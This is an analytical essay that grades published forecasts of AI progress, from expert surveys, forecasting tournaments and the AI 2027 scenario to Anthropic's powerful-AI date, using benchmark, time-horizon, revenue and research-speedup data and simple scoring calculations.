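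### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers included 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts several years later. By his count, the median forecast was too late for six milestones and too early for six others. The researchers had expected AI to write the essay in 2023, and he judges that it did so that year. The only badly overdue milestone was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had given AI a 90% chance of doing by the time he graded the forecasts.

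The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the year by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance of happening. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that AI had reached in 2019.

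Grading only the milestones that have already happened exaggerates the error, because the first to happen are the most likely to have come earlier than forecast. A fair test counts all 32 milestones. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three milestones would eventually come before their 10% dates, the dates by which they were given a 10% chance of happening. Eight came before those dates within about a year, which is still too many, but they aren't independent errors because a single system accounted for several of them.

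Alexander suspects that the researchers were partly reporting how hard each task sounded. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone slipped by three years. If people say "about six years" whenever a problem seems moderately hard, they will look prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. A good score from one period is therefore weak evidence for a forecasting method if nobody knows why the method worked.

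In the same year as the second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports their dates for an AI system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test and three other tests:

| Group | Median date | 90% range |
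|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| Experts in all fields | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |

The organisers rewarded long-range forecasts by *reciprocal scoring*, in which people earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages effort but can't show whether the group is right. Forecasters will eventually be able to check the ranges against events, because if a system passes all four tests before 2035, that date will fall outside the superforecasters' range. In 2023, Hadshar found little evidence that superforecasters' skill extended to technology or distant dates.

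Their answers also depended on the question. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two more years can hardly explain.

Forecasts on Metaculus offer a larger sample. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, which compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI because those questions were harder.

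### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest survey is a good test of people who expect AGI soon. Half its respondents thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
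| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

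OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath and made the task easier for people who answered late. The benchmark forecasts were still good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. A forecaster who graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence had likewise been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue.

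Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could be chance, so the results did not show whose expected date was more accurate.

Todd's review of October 2026 covers a longer period and reaches a stronger conclusion, that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. His evidence comes largely from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025:

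| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
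| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Other records support part of this. METR measured the 3.1 hours, and Epoch AI's figure of 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 agrees with Todd's 40%. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion favors his earlier view, but he also grades his own forecasts. Three of his five fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. If each range had an 80% chance of containing the result, he would get three or fewer right 26% of the time by chance.

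Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. He had placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the fast trend continued. He had also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores 2% can be only a few years from being solved. Because both mistakes affect every benchmark at once, the three surprises about mathematics, programming and time horizons are weaker evidence than three independent surprises would be.

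According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only company leaders were too optimistic. A recent projection by Amodei, a company leader, will help show how over-optimistic they are. Observer reports that in January 2026 he thought the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish. By Todd's rule of thumb, this could take until July 2027, so it is too early to judge the projection.

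Some optimistic predictions failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded statements by named people, rates this prediction as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one, and the forecast scores 0.36.

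Mathematics may nevertheless be the largest error in the other direction. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, and in October it announced results on hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the September proof, and doing so could take several years. If it holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027. He would score 0.86 if the proof is valid and 0.005 if nobody has a valid one by then.

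In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022, they expected it in 2037. People who misjudged mathematics this badly may also have misjudged high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but AI is easier to train on mathematics than on most subjects because computers can check many answers with little computation.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a third of the scenario's pace.

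The group averaged the categories of prediction and got a pace of 58% to 66%, which it summarized as 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which is a weaker indicator of what AI can do. The group deserves credit for not choosing the average that made its scenario look more accurate.

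The measures behind the single figure differ widely. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected version of the group's old model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the faulty chart that most readers had seen.

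The forecast of how much AI speeds up research software scored especially badly. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting speedup, and less because it had changed its view of the rate. The member added that a score of 80%, which a reader had taken to be for revenue, was the average of the scores for revenue and valuation.

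In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the list. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest measures, so its removal may account for some of the increase. The new grades include clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge its AI projects in mid-2026.

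To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's remaining time:

date = start + (scenario's date − start) / pace

The takeoff in the scenario begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. At a pace of 65%, those months take 32, which gives December 2027. The scenario's end, in December 2027, moves to June 2029. These match the group's "late-2027 to mid-2029". The result also depends on the month in which the reader assumes that the scenario and the world were level:

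| Start of the comparison | Pace of 65% | Pace of 75% | Pace of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | January 2028 | September 2027 | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| July 2025 | October 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 |

At a 65% pace, starting six months later brings the date forward by about three months, but at 90% it makes almost no difference. The choice of milestone also changes the result. The group's old chart put the superhuman coder in March 2027, not January. With that target, the April start and a 75% pace give October 2027 instead of August.

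A reader can also project from the recent pace alone. Over the first nine months, events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace and so covered 5.9 months of it. If the average pace for the 16 months to August 2026 was 75%, events had covered 12 months of the scenario by then. That leaves 6.1 months covered in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of 88%. At that rate, the takeoff would come in June 2027. This calculation treats the two lists of predictions as comparable, but they are only partly so.

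None of these dates allows for a change of pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But by November the evidence suggested a faster pace. thezvi quotes the group's calculation, based on METR's report on Anthropic, that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Much the same measure had lowered the grade in February.

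The group's markers for the end of 2026 are likely to give a mixed result. The scenario puts the leading company's annualized revenue at $55 billion, and Anthropic had already reached about $65 billion, according to Todd. A central version of the old model puts the 80% time horizon at three working weeks, or 120 hours. The horizon was 3.1 hours in April, and doubling every four months would bring it to only about 13 hours by the end of December.

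Even a perfect grade would leave the dates for superintelligence uncertain, because they depend on a later stage of the forecast, in which AI takes over research and progress speeds up many times over. The grading covers the period so far, in which AI has gradually become a better programmer. In August, Kokotajlo gave the method modest weight, moving his date for an automated coder one month earlier because of it.

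### What Anthropic's date required of 2026

Another way to test a forecast before its target date is to work out what must be true months earlier. In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt did this for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He built a schedule that would lead to it in March 2027.

He started from *AI 2027*, where something equivalent appears in September 2027, and judged that by October 2025 the world had reached the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months then had to fit into 17 real months, so progress had to run at about 1.6 times the scenario's pace. The grades above put the actual pace at 0.65 to 0.9 times the scenario's.

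| Month | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |

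Greenblatt expected progress three to four times slower than this, with December 2026 looking like the row for March.

The length of tasks AI can complete kept pace with the forecast until spring and then probably fell behind. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate how long a task AI can complete inside a company. Halving gives about six hours for Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and at least eight hours, a full working day, for Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16. AI reached the full working day about a month later than forecast. The next step, two working weeks by June, would have needed a METR horizon of 160 hours. METR cannot measure horizons that long, but a four-month doubling time from 16 hours gives well under 30 hours by June.

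Extrapolating a model's time horizon from its other scores isn't a safe substitute for measuring it. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd used Anthropic's capability index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* to estimate the model's 80% horizon at about six hours, twice what METR measured.

Measures of speed are much more favourable to the forecast. Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of about 4 in April and 12 in October, both above the schedule. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October poll very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Thomas Kwa at METR made a more cautious calculation in July, arguing that an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor implies a speedup of more than 2 under standard economic assumptions.

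Greenblatt's rule of thumb was that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 70% faster by October. If the rule is right and faster engineering was the only cause, Anthropic's engineers were working ten times as fast, double the September marker. But AI may also have helped choose and analyse experiments, in which case the engineers' speedup could be smaller.

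The December marker looks hardest to meet. In late October, METR found that research at Anthropic still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. That left the company only about two months to automate all of the work.

Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would move to earlier dates and Anthropic should move to later ones. Progress did fall roughly between the two. Two of his own forecasts were too slow. He projected from METR's trend that models would reach time horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but they reached them in April. He also expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion in annualized revenue by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that by July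 2026.

Greenblatt's test can be scored at the start of July 2027. If nothing like powerful AI exists by then, he will score 0.004 for the 6% chance he gave Anthropic's date, and Anthropic will score 0.25 if its "expect" meant 50%. Despite the gap in scores, that result would favour Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's by only 1.9 to 1 (0.94 / 0.5), because an event given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the result will favour Anthropic's view by 8.3 to 1 (0.5 / 0.06).

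### From benchmarks to broad automation

The main objection to this scoring is that even if AI beats forecasts on benchmarks, that does not confirm when AGI will arrive. Two people can expect the same test scores and disagree by decades about AGI because one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other does not. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and an important difference between him and Lifland is how much weight they give benchmark progress.

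Naam's data suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work may be wide. AI succeeds 80% of the time at real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from general capability scores gives a horizon 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten reduces the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings, which is about seven months at four months per doubling. If the gap stayed that size, it would barely change a forecast.

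Slower growth would change the forecast far more. From 16 minutes in October 2026, AI needs 12.9 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. It would get there in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, and in mid-2035 if each takes eight. Naam's evidence of slower growth comes from OpenAI's figures for June to October. That is a short period, however, and companies may give AI harder work as it improves. Anthropic, whose progress METR studied, has not published comparable data.

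The economic evidence is also weaker than either side tends to suggest. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but he and most other forecasters predicted this, including people who expect AGI soon. Suppose someone with an early date would have given "no large effect by late 2026" an 85% chance, and someone with a late date 98%. The absence of an effect then favours the late date by only 1.15 to 1. Observer adds that companies would need more than a decade to absorb existing AI even if all progress stopped, so current economic output is a poor measure of what the newest systems can do.

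Revenue is the best economic evidence for the early dates, because customers pay for what they find useful and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. But revenue of $100 billion a year is a thousandth of the $100 trillion that AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation treats as transformative. AI can also earn a great deal by assisting workers without replacing any of them.

Research speed bears more directly on forecasts that depend on AI improving AI. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at about 2 but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also says progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. It saw no major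 obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right if the extra money went into data, staff and experiments. In that case, AI would explain less of the acceleration, which could fade when spending levels off. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

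Forecasters can learn more from the next round of scoring by choosing questions on which people with early and late dates disagree. Suppose the early group gives an 80% chance that some benchmark will pass 90% next year and the late group gives 75%. If the benchmark passes 90%, the result favours the early group by only 1.07 to 1. Now suppose the early group gives a 70% chance that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks will pass two hours by the end of 2027, and the late group gives 15%. Reaching two hours would take three doublings from 16 minutes. A yes would favour the early group by 4.7 to 1, and a no would favour the late group by 2.8 to 1.
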